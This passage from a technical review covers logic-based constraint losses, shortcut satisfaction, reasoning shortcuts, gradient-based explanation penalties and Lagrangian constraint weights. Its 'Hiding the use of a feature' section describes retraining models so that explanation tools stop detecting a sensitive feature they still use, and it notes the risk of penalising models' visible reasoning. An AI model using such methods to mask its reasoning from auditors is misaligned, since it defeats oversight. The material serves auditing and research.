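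It is harder to say which logic works best in practice. In *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023), Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan trained image classifiers with DL2 and eight fuzzy versions of "if". One rule required the model to rate "truck" at least as likely as "dog" whenever it gave "car" at least a 10% chance. On a set of small colour photographs, the model obeyed rules of this kind 49% of the time without any constraint, 52% with DL2 and 81% with the Reichenbach formula, with almost the same accuracy. On pictures of clothing, the Łukasiewicz formula raised compliance from 84% to 97% but cut accuracy from 78% to 65%.

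These comparisons depend heavily on the weight λ. On the colour photographs, the best weight ranged from 0.4 for DL2 to 10 for one of the fuzzy versions. Neither accuracy nor compliance changed steadily in one direction as the weight increased, and short trial runs did not reliably predict longer ones. Flinkow and colleagues warn that a badly chosen weight can make a logic that should do well perform worse than a weaker one. Rankings of logics therefore partly reflect how well each was tuned.

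A newer proposal tries to combine the advantages of the minimum with those of addition. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, let losses range over all real numbers, with anything at or below zero counting as true. They score "P and Q" as

(1/h) × log(e^(ha) + e^(hb))

where a and b are the two losses and h is a setting called hardness. For losses of 2 and 1, this gives 2.31 at h = 1 and 2.001 at h = 5. As h grows, the score approaches the larger loss, but the smaller one always keeps some influence on the gradient. "P and P" exceeds P by (log 2)/h, or about 0.14 at h = 5, so repetition still matters, but by a known and small amount. And because a satisfied rule can go below zero, training can continue to push it away from the edge of violation, where DL2's gradient would already have vanished.

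They tested the logic with a rule that small changes to an image must never make a piece of clothing look more like footwear, or the reverse. For models trained with DL2, an automated attack found no violation on 99.8% of test images, but a formal verifier could prove the rule for only 31%. With the new logic, the figures were 99% and 87%. Another rule, about dice, required the model to report exactly one of each pair of opposite faces. The verified share was only 15%, compared with 6% for a model trained without any rule, and results varied by about ten points between runs. The models are small, and no theorem yet links a given loss value to whether the rule is satisfied.

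### True because the "if" part is false

In all of these logics, as in ordinary logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. Suppose the official from earlier sections asks the funding model to recommend a site visit for every proposal it rates as high-risk. A model that never rates a proposal as high-risk fully satisfies this rule.

Training often pushes the model toward that solution. Under the Reichenbach formula, the rule's truth value is 1 − p + pq, which is 0.73 when p = 0.3 and q = 0.1. Lowering p by 0.01 raises the truth value by 0.009, while raising q by 0.01 raises it by only 0.003. Gradient descent therefore pushes P down three times as hard as it pushes Q up.

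The imbalance also grows during training, because the upward push on Q has strength p, which shrinks as P falls. If training could move the two values directly, in very small steps and with no other loss, it would end with p at zero and q at only about 0.15. Starting from p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, it would end as the expert intended, with q at 1 and p still at about 0.57. The outcome depends on whether p + q starts above or below 1. If it starts below 1, training on the rule teaches the model to stop asserting P. A real network can't move p and q independently of everything else, but the same two pushes act on it.

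Semantic loss also lets a model satisfy the rule emptily, because it represents the rule's meaning exactly, and that meaning includes the case where P is false. The rule fails only when P is true and Q is false, which has probability p(1 − q) if the two are drawn independently. The probability of satisfying the rule is therefore 1 − p + pq, which is again the Reichenbach formula.

Lowering P is sometimes correct. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (2020) discusses the rule that all ravens are black, and a model that classifies an object as a raven that isn't black. The object may actually be black, or it may not be a raven. Since most things are neither ravens nor black, the second correction will often be the right one. However, the loss determines the correction from the current values of p and q, without any evidence about the object.

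Examples unrelated to a rule strengthen a model's tendency to satisfy it emptily. He, Dai and Li (2022), in *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, call this tendency implication bias and show it in a small artificial dataset of coloured shapes. Every blue item was a circle, but three of the four groups of items were neither blue nor circles. The model at first predicted the colours correctly. After training on shape labels and a single rule, such as "if blue, then circle", it no longer called anything blue. In one run it also got shapes wrong, although it had labels for them.

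For a red triangle, the model might give "blue" a value p of 0.05 and "circle" a value q of 0. The loss, p(1 − q), is then only 0.05, but its push on "blue" is 1 − q = 1, the maximum. When most examples are like this, their combined push can outweigh that of the few examples the rule was written for.

The problem matters more because "if … then" rules are common. *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints*, a survey by Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz (2022), found that most work in the field writes its background knowledge in that form.

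### A test with missing sixes

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) provide the clearest experimental evidence in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*. They removed the labels from every 6 in MNIST and instead gave the model the rule "if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, then it is a 6". Someone who can recognise a 9 could learn to recognise a 6 from this rule alone. They then measured how often the model's predictions for real sixes satisfied the whole rule, and how often they satisfied its "then" part.

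| Method | Accuracy on all digits | Rule satisfied on sixes | Sixes classified as 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 89.4% | 27.4% | 0.0% |
| Semantic loss | 85.5% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| DL2 | 89.3% | 91.3% | 0.0% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 98.8% | 98.9% | 97.7% |

Semantic loss and DL2 both raised compliance above 90% without teaching the model to recognise a single 6. The models had learned to stop classifying an upside-down 6 as a 9. Judged by compliance rate alone, the update would have looked like a success. As the final two columns show, an engineer can easily check for this by reporting how often the "then" part is true in cases where it should be. Flinkow and colleagues' compliance rates for related classes do not separate empty compliance from real compliance, so some of the improvement there could be empty too.

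The method in the last row rewrites the rule as "not P, or Q" and gives each half its own adjustable weight. Training learns these weights, called dual variables, together with the model, and over time they converge on Q for the sixes. The empty solution still has zero loss because it satisfies the rule, but the method changes how training proceeds and so which solution it is likely to reach. The method also worked on three further tasks, where semantic loss required too much computation.

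He and colleagues keep the rule as it is and change how much each example counts. One version ignores every example whose loss is below a threshold. Another squares each loss, which in the red triangle example above cuts the push from 1 to 0.1. They tested both on photographs arranged as sums, where each class of object stood for a digit. The task had a hundred rules of the form "if the first two are 5 and 2, then the answer is 07". With one labelled photograph per class, ordinary fuzzy loss reached 19% accuracy, semantic loss 68%, and both reweighted versions about 86%. On a second task, where the rules only gave the broad group each class belonged to, reweighting gained less than one percentage point over using no rules.

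Squaring scales the push on P and the push on Q by the same factor, so at p = 0.3 and q = 0.1 the push on P is still three times the push on Q. Squaring helps only if enough relevant examples have high enough values of p to dominate the update once the irrelevant examples contribute less.

An expert can also strengthen the rule to "P if and only if Q", so that denying P no longer satisfies it when Q is true. This works if the expert has listed every condition that implies Q. If "fish" follows from "shark" and the expert forgets about trout, the strengthened rule implies that a trout is not a fish. He et al. found that accuracy fell as they removed rules from the list, because each omission introduced a false statement.

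### Right answers from the wrong concepts

A model can also satisfy a rule with both its "if" and "then" parts true, even though each part represents something other than what was intended. This happens in neuro-symbolic systems, where a neural network turns an image into named concepts and explicit rules connect those concepts to a decision.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe a self-driving car with the rule that it must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Its training images have labels for "stop" and "go" but none for the concepts. The network may learn to switch on its "red light" output whenever it sees either a red light or a pedestrian. Every decision is still correct and the rule always holds. But suppose someone reuses the network in an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency if no pedestrians are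 on the road. The network would then report a pedestrian as a red light, and the ambulance would drive on.

This is a reasoning shortcut, which Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define as a set of learned concepts that fits the training labels as well as any can but does not match the true concepts. More training images of the same kind don't help, because the shortcut gives the correct labels for those too. Marconato and colleagues show that shortcuts affect systems trained with semantic loss or fuzzy losses, as well as systems that apply the rules in a separate reasoning layer.

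They also give a way to count the shortcuts, which is to list every combination of true concepts that occurs in the data and count the ways to relabel those combinations so that the rule still produces the right decision each time. The car can encounter four combinations: nothing, a red light, a pedestrian, or both. "Nothing" must keep its label because only it means "go". The network can report each of the other three as any of the three, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible relabellings, of which one is correct.

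Four things determine the count: the rule itself, which combinations the training data cover, the loss, and the structure of the network that extracts the concepts. Each suggests a remedy. The effect on the car is easy to work out:

| What the engineer adds | Relabellings left |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 |
| Concept labels for images with a pedestrian and no red light | 9 |
| A loss term that requires different combinations to stay distinguishable, so that the image can be reconstructed | 6 |
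| A second task, with the ambulance stopping exactly when there is a pedestrian | 4 |
| Separate networks, with one seeing only the road and the other only the traffic light | 1 |

The last option requires someone to separate the road from the traffic light in every image beforehand, so it is less ideal than it looks. The second task leaves four relabellings because, when a pedestrian is present, neither decision depends on whether there is also a red light. Concept labels for every combination would solve the problem completely, but they would require the annotation that the rules were supposed to replace. Marconato and colleagues still list finding an effective remedy that takes few resources as an open problem, and warn that accuracy on training data, and often on test data, does not reveal a shortcut.

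An engineer can at least check a set of rules before training. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat the search for shortcuts as a logic puzzle. Suppose four outputs should stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the rules say that the first and last add up to 3 and so do the middle two. Eight assignments of the digits satisfy both rules. Telling the system that the second output is 1 leaves two. (The paper gives four, which is the number if outputs may share a digit.)

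Checking only for pairs of concepts that could trade places can miss shortcuts. Takemura and colleagues construct a set of rules that blocks every such swap but still lets three or more concepts trade places in a cycle. Their program lists all the alternative assignments and adds rules until only the intended one remains. It needs the rules in explicit form and an engineer who can state the intended assignment. Deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

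Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, change how the network connects to the rules, so that each output corresponds to exactly one logical statement and the gradient from a broken rule goes directly to the outputs responsible. They report fewer shortcuts of both kinds, including on a version of the missing-sixes test. But one of their examples shows that no such design can supply information missing from the rules and data. Its training data contain only the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4, with the totals given. Reading every 2 as a 3, every 3 as a 2 and every 4 as a 3 gives the same totals, so nothing in those rules or data favours the correct reading.

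## Can a loss term make a model decide for the right reasons?

The car that reports a pedestrian as a red light stops correctly, but for the wrong reason. Models that contain no explicit rules can do the same. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) cites a model meant to help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to treat first. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the model learned that it lowers a patient's risk, because the asthmatic patients in the data had received better care and so had done better than the others. A hospital that used the model could have made asthmatic patients wait longer for treatment.

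An expert who notices this kind of mistake will usually say "do not rely on this feature". An engineer can delete the feature if it is a single column in a table, but that is harder when it is a hospital's tag somewhere on an X-ray, or when it is relevant for some patients but misleading for others. Ross and colleagues therefore keep the feature and add a loss term that discourages the model from using it.

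### The input gradient

The input gradient is the gradient of the model's output with respect to its inputs, with the parameters held fixed. It has one number per feature, and a large number means a small change in that feature would change the prediction. The slope of predicted funding against population, which the trend rules used, is one entry in the funding model's input gradient. A 28-by-28-pixel black-and-white image has an input gradient with 784 entries, which an engineer can display as a heat map.

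An engineer could push the gradient to be large for features the expert marks as relevant, or small for features the expert marks as irrelevant. Ross and colleagues chose the second option. The first is difficult because a model that makes a prediction with high confidence can have a small gradient even for features it properly relies on, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be.

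Their loss has three parts:

L′ = L + λ₁R + λ₂ × (the sum of the squared parameters)

L is the cross-entropy, the standard task loss for classifiers. For each example it is −log of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The last part is weight decay. The middle part is the constraint term:

R = the sum over examples n and features d of (A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd of the sum over classes k of log ŷ_nk)²

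Here x_nd is feature d of example n, and ŷ_nk is the probability the model gives to class k for that example. The annotation mask A is a table of zeros and ones with a row for each example and a column for each feature. An entry of 1 means the feature should not affect the prediction for that example. Multiplying by A removes every other feature from the term, and squaring makes positive and negative slopes count equally.

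R is zero if A contains only zeros. If A contains only ones, R discourages sensitivity to every input, which can improve accuracy on new data by itself, much as weight decay can.

Ross and colleagues report that penalising the slope of the summed log probabilities worked better than other choices. A two-class example suggests why. Suppose the model adds 2 to a project's score if the project is in the north, then applies a sigmoid. When the predicted probability is 0.99, its slope with respect to region is 2 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.02, so a penalty on that slope would do little to discourage the model from using region. The slope of the summed logarithms is 2 × (1 − 2 × 0.99), or −1.96, so penalising it still has an effect when predictions are confident. However, the same formula gives zero when the probability is exactly 0.5, so the penalty vanishes there.

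The mask often starts as a general statement, even though it has a row for every example and so looks like observation-level feedback. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) points out that a program can fill in the mask when the irrelevant feature is easy to recognise or appears in a systematic way. For example, a program can turn "ignore the hospital tag" into thousands of rows of A without anyone drawing a box around the tag.

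### Decoy MNIST

Ross and colleagues tested the term on a version of MNIST with a planted clue. Each image has a 4×4-pixel grey square in a random corner. In the training images, the shade of the square is 255 − 25 × the digit, so a 0 has a square of shade 255 and a 9 has a square of shade 30. In the test images, the shade is random.

On ordinary MNIST, their small network classified 98% of training images and 96% of test images correctly. On Decoy MNIST, it reached 99.6% in training but only 55% in testing. The problem was not visible in the training accuracy, because the clue made the training task easier. When they set A to 1 on the squares and retrained, test accuracy returned to its level on ordinary MNIST.

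A second test joined measurements of flowers to measurements of breast tumours, so that the flower columns also predicted the label. Average test accuracy was 92%, but fell to 81% when the flower columns were missing from the test data. When those columns were masked during training, accuracy was almost the same whether or not the test data included them.

The method also controlled which of two valid rules a model learned. In a set of tiny coloured images, a model could identify the class either from the four corners or from three pixels in the top row. Models trained normally learned the corner rule every time. Masking the corners made the model learn the other rule, but this required about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the dataset. Fifty were enough if every training batch included some of them.

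When nobody knows which feature to mask, Ross and colleagues train a model, mask whatever it relied on most, train another, and repeat. This produces models that use different features, and an expert can choose among them. On Decoy MNIST, the second model already recovered the normal accuracy.

### Why validation accuracy picks the wrong weight

Engineers usually choose a penalty weight by trying several and keeping the one that gives the best accuracy on validation data held back from training. That procedure would fail here because the validation images come from the same source as the training images, so their grey squares also reveal the digit. A model that uses the squares would score near 99.6% on the validation images, and one that ignores the squares would score about 96%, so the best weight would appear to be zero.

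Ross and colleagues raise λ₁, the weight on the gradient term R, until the weighted term is about as large as the cross-entropy. If the cross-entropy starts at 2.3 per image, the value for guessing evenly among ten digits, and R starts at 0.0023 per image, λ₁ should be about 1,000, which is the value they used in most experiments. Matching the sizes also accounts for the input's units. Rescaling pixels from 0–255 to 0–1 makes every slope 255 times larger and every squared slope about 65,000 times larger, so no fixed λ₁ would suit both scales.

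They reason that a term similar in size to the label loss can push training away from solutions that use the forbidden feature without outweighing the labels. Making λ₁ ten times larger or smaller than this made little difference to the model, while a far larger value reduced its accuracy to chance. This is a rule of thumb, and they checked it against test images with randomised squares. An engineer dealing with a real hospital tag may have no images in which the tag is randomised. If some are available, the engineer could use them as validation data and choose the weight in the usual way.

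### Random annotations can work as well as real ones

A rise in test accuracy doesn't show that the model learned from the expert's feedback. The clearest evidence comes from visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures. Such models often guess from the question alone. If most training questions that begin "what sport" have the answer "tennis", a model can answer most of them correctly without using the picture. The VQA-CP benchmark tests for this by making different answers common in the training and test sets.

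Two methods, HINT and SCR, had raised accuracy on it by 8 to 10 points using records of where people looked or how they explained their answers. HINT penalises the model when its gradients rank the regions of the picture differently from how people rank them. SCR penalises the model when an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one does. Both methods push the model to use the right regions, unlike the term used on Decoy MNIST.

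In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) trained the same methods with the wrong regions. They inverted the human importance scores in one run and drew the scores at random in others.

| Regions promoted in training | HINT, test accuracy | SCR, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary model) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Those people found relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
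| Those people found irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed for the whole run | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn on every pass over the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences among the last four rows are not statistically significant. The variants of each method were also right and wrong on the same questions about 90% of the time.

Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the penalties helped by interfering with training. Accuracy on the training set fell from 84% to between 70% and 76%, which suggests that the models had partly forgotten which answers were common. On a benchmark where the same answers are common in training and testing, the penalties lowered accuracy from 64.4% to about 61%. A model trained with a much cruder penalty, which pushed the scores of all answers towards zero on 1% of the training data, reached 48.9% accuracy on VQA-CP without human annotation.

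They also checked which regions most influenced the models' correct answers. The most influential region was among the three most relevant ones in only 29.76% of correct answers for HINT and 19.78% for SCR. Both figures were higher than with irrelevant or random regions, so the human annotations shifted the models' attention somewhat, but accuracy did not depend on that shift.

Any study of an explanation penalty therefore needs a control run with the same penalty and weight but random annotations. The benefit of the expert's feedback is the gap between that run and the run with the expert's annotations. For HINT, this gap is 0.1 points, whereas the gap between HINT and the ordinary model is 8.1 points. Shrestha and colleagues also ask researchers to report training accuracy, because a model that really used the picture should not get much worse on its training set.

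Ross and colleagues published before this control existed. Their results on coloured images come close to passing it, since the choice of pixels to mask determined which rule the model learned. They did not report results with a random mask for Decoy MNIST, so a general reduction in sensitivity could account for part of the recovery there.

### A method that passes the control

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) addressed this question most directly in *VisFIS*. They trained question-answering models with four added loss terms. The first trains the model to answer correctly when it sees only the important regions, and the second trains it to be uncertain when it sees only the unimportant ones. The third penalises the model when its gradient assigns importance to unimportant regions, and the fourth rewards similarity between the gradient and the human annotation. They measured accuracy on three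 datasets, using test questions whose common answers differed from those in training.

| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| With real annotations | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| With random annotations | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

Random annotations made the model worse than training on labels alone, so the gains in the middle row come from what people marked. The largest gain was on CLEVR-XAI, which has computer-generated pictures and exact annotations. With a stronger pre-trained model on the same dataset, the gain over labels alone shrank to about one point.

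The reply also confirms much of the criticism. Five earlier methods scored between 35.4% and 38.3% on CLEVR-XAI, close to the 36.8% from training on labels alone. Ying and colleagues combine four terms, two of which change the model's input, so only part of their success can be credited to penalties on explanations. Used alone, the term that penalises unimportant regions added 2.1 points, and the one that rewards similarity to the human annotation added 4.8.

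They also distinguish plausible explanations, which resemble what a person would say, from faithful ones, which reflect what the model uses. When an explanation was highly faithful, predictions were right about 90% of the time if it was also highly plausible and about 12.5% of the time if it was not. When it was unfaithful, plausibility was almost no help in judging whether the prediction was right. A penalty that only makes heat maps look sensible may therefore achieve very little.

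Later results are similarly mixed. *CAMAL* (2026), which guides a model's attention with outlines of the relevant objects, found that attention improved consistently, while gains on the task were smaller and varied with the setting. *Divisive Decisions* (2025) supervised image classifiers' heat maps with human annotations. Accuracy on ordinary test images did not improve. On the harder tests, the AUC for detecting synthetic faces rose from 0.602 to 0.651, but detection of fake irises did not improve. For text, *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) reviews studies that used the words people marked as important and finds gains in only some of them.

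*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) provides the most favourable recent evidence. It compared ways to correct image classifiers when data are scarce and the misleading clue is strong, and found that methods that use explanations generally beat those that do not. But results for RR-ClArC, a descendant of the "right reasons" penalty, varied widely and depended heavily on its settings, which is a problem because its weight is already hard to choose.

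In *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025), ten models trained on the same data agreed with one another more often when training included the reasons for the labels, a further benefit that doesn't depend on higher accuracy. Models trained on labels alone needed much larger datasets to agree as often. This is consistent with the idea that many rules can fit a small dataset and that the expert's reasons narrow the choice.

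### Flat at every example, but not in between

The gradient at a point describes the model only very close to that point. Suppose the official tells the engineer that the funding model must not rely on region, which the data record as 0 for the south and 1 for the north. The engineer masks the region column and trains until R is zero. The model's prediction could then depend on region r as follows:

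f(r) = 0.3 + 0.4 × (3r² − 2r³)

The slope of the model's prediction with respect to r is 2.4 × r × (1 − r), which is zero at r = 0 and r = 1. Every real project has one of those two values, so the constraint term is exactly zero. Yet the model gives a southern project a 30% chance of funding and an otherwise identical northern one 70%. The prediction rises entirely between 0 and 1, where there are no projects at which to measure the slope.

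Heo and colleagues showed the same effect with a small network and two features, one of them irrelevant. With the gradient penalty, the boundary between the classes was almost perfectly insensitive to the irrelevant feature at every training example, but it curved between examples. Strong weight decay straightened it. The researchers also proved, for a simpler kind of model, that a zero gradient at the training points limits the effect of larger changes only if the model is very smooth overall. Forcing a model to be that smooth can stop it from fitting the features it should use.

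Results from Ying and colleagues suggest that this happens in larger models too. They measured how often the model's answer stayed the same when they added unimportant regions back into a picture. The rate was 77.9% after training on labels alone and 76.3% after adding only the term that penalises the importance of those regions, so the penalty had not made the answers less dependent on them. Training the model directly to give the same answer with and without the regions raised the rate to 93.1%, though accuracy on the shifted test questions fell slightly.

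Heo and colleagues also change the irrelevant features during training and require the model to still give the correct answer. One version searches for the change that most harms the model's prediction. They compared it with the gradient penalty on a harder version of Decoy MNIST. Each image has a simple coloured decoy beside the digit, and the two swap places at random. Test images carry the decoy of a different digit.

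| Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst digit |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 15.1% | 10.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Worst-case changes to the decoy | 67.6% | 51.4% |
| Both | 96.9% | 95.8% |

The gradient penalty reduced the model's sensitivity to the decoy to only about 0.002, but it also reduced the model's sensitivity to the digit. The decoy's gradient was still about a quarter the size of the digit's. A low R can therefore mean that the model has become less sensitive to everything, just as a trend rule can produce flat predictions.

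Changing the irrelevant features has a different weakness, since there may be too many of them. Heo and colleagues analyze a linear model with one relevant but noisy feature and D irrelevant ones, each of which reveals the answer. Training with random changes to the irrelevant features leaves a weight of K/(K + D) on the relevant one, where K is larger when that feature is less noisy. With K = 10, the weight is 0.91 for one irrelevant feature and 0.02 for 400, which half an image might contain. This is probably why the two methods work much better together.

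On photographs of skin lesions, the penalty improved accuracy on some harmless lesions but reduced it on cancers, a tradeoff that average accuracy doesn't show. About half of the harmless lesions in the dataset have a coloured patch beside them, and none of the cancers do. The gradient penalty on the patch raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but accuracy on cancers fell from 79.6% to 63.2%. Some of the original 79.6% came from the shortcut, because a model that treats a missing patch as a sign of cancer can classify cancers correctly without using the lesion's appearance. Even so, a clinic would want to know about the drop before accepting the update. Combining the two methods gave 69.6% on harmless lesions without a patch and 70.4% on cancers.

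### Hiding the use of a feature

An engineer might get a model with flat gradients by accident. Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues, in *You Shouldn’t Trust Me* (2020), set out to produce one on purpose. They started from trained models that used a sensitive feature such as gender, race or age, and retrained them with

L′ = L + (α/n) × the sum over the n examples of |∂L/∂x_j|

where x_j is the sensitive feature and α is a penalty weight, which they set to 3. This is nearly the same loss as the one in *Right for the Right Reasons*. It takes the gradient of the task loss instead of the log probabilities, uses absolute values instead of squares, and masks one column for everybody. An engineer who sincerely wants a model to ignore gender and one who wants to hide that it uses gender could run the same code.

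They then applied six popular methods for measuring which features matter. One of these, LIME, makes many altered copies of an example, records the model's predictions for them, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Before retraining, LIME ranked gender among the five most important features for about 4,000 people in a model that predicts income from census data. After retraining, it did so for about 29. The other methods gave similar results, and the effect also held for people outside the training data.

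Test accuracy fell by two to three percentage points on three of the four datasets and by four to six on the fourth, a small set of German credit records. Between 7% and 19% of predictions changed. But anyone who checked only accuracy and feature importance would have seen a model that performed almost as well as before and appeared to ignore the sensitive feature.

Dimanov and colleagues considered two explanations for this. The retrained model might have stopped using gender and switched to related features, such as being recorded as a husband or a wife. Or it might still use gender, with the slope flattened at the data points as in the funding example. To test this, they trained more models with the sensitive feature set to the same value for everyone, so that any information about it had to come from related features. Those models were clearly less accurate than the retrained ones, which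 suggests that the retrained models still used the sensitive feature itself.

The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites the same work for the first explanation, in which related features absorb the apparent importance of a protected one. Dimanov and colleagues' own comparison supports the second more, but only indirectly, because networks trained in different ways can differ in accuracy for other reasons. LIME does alter the sensitive feature, so a model that depended on that feature as strongly as before should have been harder to disguise from LIME. The models may well have used the feature less than before, but more than the measurements implied.

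Gradients can still be useful for studying a model whose training did not penalise them. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 language models to follow hidden decision rules and asked automated investigators to predict each model's decisions from ten examples. When the models gave no explanation or a false one, information from gradients improved the predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points. Gradients are much weaker evidence once training has included a term that makes them small. The same worry applies to penalising visible reasoning, as *R-Align* (2026) does with the written justifications of models that grade other models' answers.

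### Changing the feature and watching the output

To test whether the funding model uses region, the engineer can take projects that were not in the training data, switch each from south to north or north to south, leave everything else unchanged, and record how far the predicted chance of funding moves and how many decisions change. For the function above, every prediction moves by 40 points, even though every gradient is zero. The test doesn't require access to the model's parameters, so an outside auditor can run it too.

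The changes should be as large as the differences that occur in real data. As with partial dependence, an average can mislead, so the engineer should also look at each project separately. Decoy MNIST already includes such a test because the squares in its test images have random shades. The network's recovery in accuracy on those images is therefore good evidence that it stopped relying on the squares, regardless of what happened to the gradients.

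Some features are hard to change realistically. Switching a project's region but not its postcode produces a project that could not exist, and the model's output for it may be uninformative. A change in the output also doesn't prove that the model is using the feature badly. *Feature salience* (2026) gives the example of a watermark across the object in a photograph. The watermark might carry no information about the class, but a good model could still use it to work out what the object looks like underneath. An expert who sees the watermark highlighted on a heat map and asks the engineer to suppress it could make that model worse.

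The test can also be reversed by changing something that ought to matter. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) found that a standard model answered 44.6% of questions correctly on a test from earlier work, but two-thirds of those correct answers did not depend on the relevant part of the picture. They then built a new test by altering the relevant object. If the answer to a question was "cat", they changed the model's description of that object to a dog or a bird and kept the question the same. The same type of model got 40.1% right on the original questions and 16.3% on the altered ones. Fewer than four of those 16.3 percentage points came from answers that ignored the relevant object, so the new test is much harder to pass by guessing.

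Reich and Schultz raised the altered score to 64.4% by correcting errors in the visual descriptions in the model's training data, without adding any penalty on its explanations. At least for this model, unreliable descriptions of the right object seem to have caused much of the failure to use it.

If the funding model never reads the region column but infers the region from postcodes, its predictions won't change when the engineer switches the region, and it may still favour the north. Dimanov and colleagues give a small example in which a model does not use age, yet every deserving older applicant gets the good outcome and the only deserving young one does not. "Do not use region" and "treat the regions alike" are therefore different requests, and the official has to say which they want. The engineer can check the first by switching the region, but checking the second requires counting decisions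 for each group.

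## Should the weight on a constraint be fixed in advance or learned during training?

A constraint term needs a weight, λ, and a person who states a rule rarely supplies one. An engineer can pick λ before training and leave it alone. Alternatively, the engineer can ask the official how much violation is acceptable and let training adjust λ until the model meets that level. The two approaches solve different problems:

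- the penalised problem: minimise L + λR, with λ fixed
- the constrained problem: minimise L subject to R ≤ ε

Suppose R is the gap between the rates at which a model recommends northern and southern projects. In the constrained problem, the official sets a limit on R, such as ε = 0.05 for a gap of five percentage points. An engineer using the penalised problem instead chooses λ and accepts whatever gap results.

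In simple cases, the constrained and penalised problems have the same solution when λ is chosen to match ε. The toy funding model has a task loss of ½(w + 1)², and R is the size of any negative slope w. If the official tolerates a slope of −0.5, so that ε = 0.5, the constrained problem and the penalised problem with λ = 0.5 are both solved by w = −0.5. In general the matching weight is 1 − ε, so a tolerance of 0.2 requires λ = 0.8.

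This works because L and R are both convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on the graph never passes below the graph. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, who argue for constraints in *Position*, prove that a matching weight exists for convex problems under mild conditions. Someone still has to know its value, which depends on the task loss as well as on ε. Here the right λ is 1 − ε, but doubling the task loss would double it for the same ε. Neural network losses are also not convex, so the proof does not cover them.

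### A problem that no fixed weight solves

Ramirez and colleagues adapt a small example from blog posts by Degrave and Korshunova. The task is to minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2.

As x grows, cos x falls and sin x rises, so when ε = 0.5, the best x is the largest one within the limit. That is x = π/6, or about 0.52, where sin x is 0.5 and cos x is about 0.866.

The penalised version minimises cos x + λ sin x. Its second derivative, −cos x − λ sin x, is negative throughout the range, so the graph is a dome and its lowest point must be at one end. The value is 1 at x = 0 and λ at x = π/2, which leaves three cases:

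- If λ is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the limit.
- If λ is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where sin x is 0. This meets the limit with plenty to spare, but the task loss is 1 when it could have been 0.866.
- If λ is exactly 1, the two ends tie.

No value of λ makes gradient descent settle at π/6. The Lagrange multiplier for this problem is 0.577, and with that weight the gradients of the two terms cancel at π/6. But the combined loss there is 1.155, its maximum, so gradient descent moves away from π/6 on either side.

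A trade-off curve, which plots the lowest possible task loss against R, explains the problem in general. Minimising L + λR is like sliding a straight line towards the curve until they touch, with λ setting the line's tilt. The line can reach any part of the curve that bulges towards it. The curve for cos x and sin x is a quarter-circle that bulges the other way, so the line touches only the two ends. An engineer can't easily check the curve's shape beforehand, because drawing it near ε means solving the constrained problem.

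The failure also depends on penalising sin x itself. If the engineer penalises only the excess, max(0, sin x − 0.5), the combined loss is 0.866 at π/6 and 0.5λ at π/2. Any λ above 1.73 then puts the minimum at π/6, although gradient descent that starts close to π/2 will still end at π/2. Ramirez and colleagues regard penalties on the excess as sound and exclude them from their criticism. The one-sided trend penalty is of this kind, with an allowed violation of zero. If the official allows a gap of 0.05 between north and south, a fixed weight on the whole gap is not of this kind, because it keeps pushing the gap down after it has fallen below the limit.

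### How training adjusts the weight

The Lagrangian method starts from a function of both the parameters and the weight, which now goes by the name of multiplier:

ℒ(θ, λ) = L(θ) + λ(R(θ) − ε), with λ ≥ 0

For a given θ, the largest value ℒ can reach as λ varies depends on whether R exceeds ε. If R is above ε, the bracket is positive and ℒ grows without limit as λ increases. If R is below ε, the bracket is negative, so ℒ is largest at λ = 0, where it equals L. If R equals ε, the second term is zero and ℒ equals L for every λ. Minimising this largest value over θ is therefore the same as minimising L over the values of θ that satisfy the constraint, since the largest value is infinite for all others.

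Training approximates this by taking small steps in both variables, uphill in λ and downhill in θ. The derivative of ℒ with respect to λ is R − ε, which gives

λ ← max(0, λ + η(R − ε))

θ ← θ − α(∇L + λ∇R)

where η is the multiplier's step size, α is the learning rate and ∇ denotes a gradient with respect to θ. The limit ε is a constant, so it drops out of the second line, which is exactly the step that a penalty with weight λ would take. A fixed penalty is the special case η = 0.

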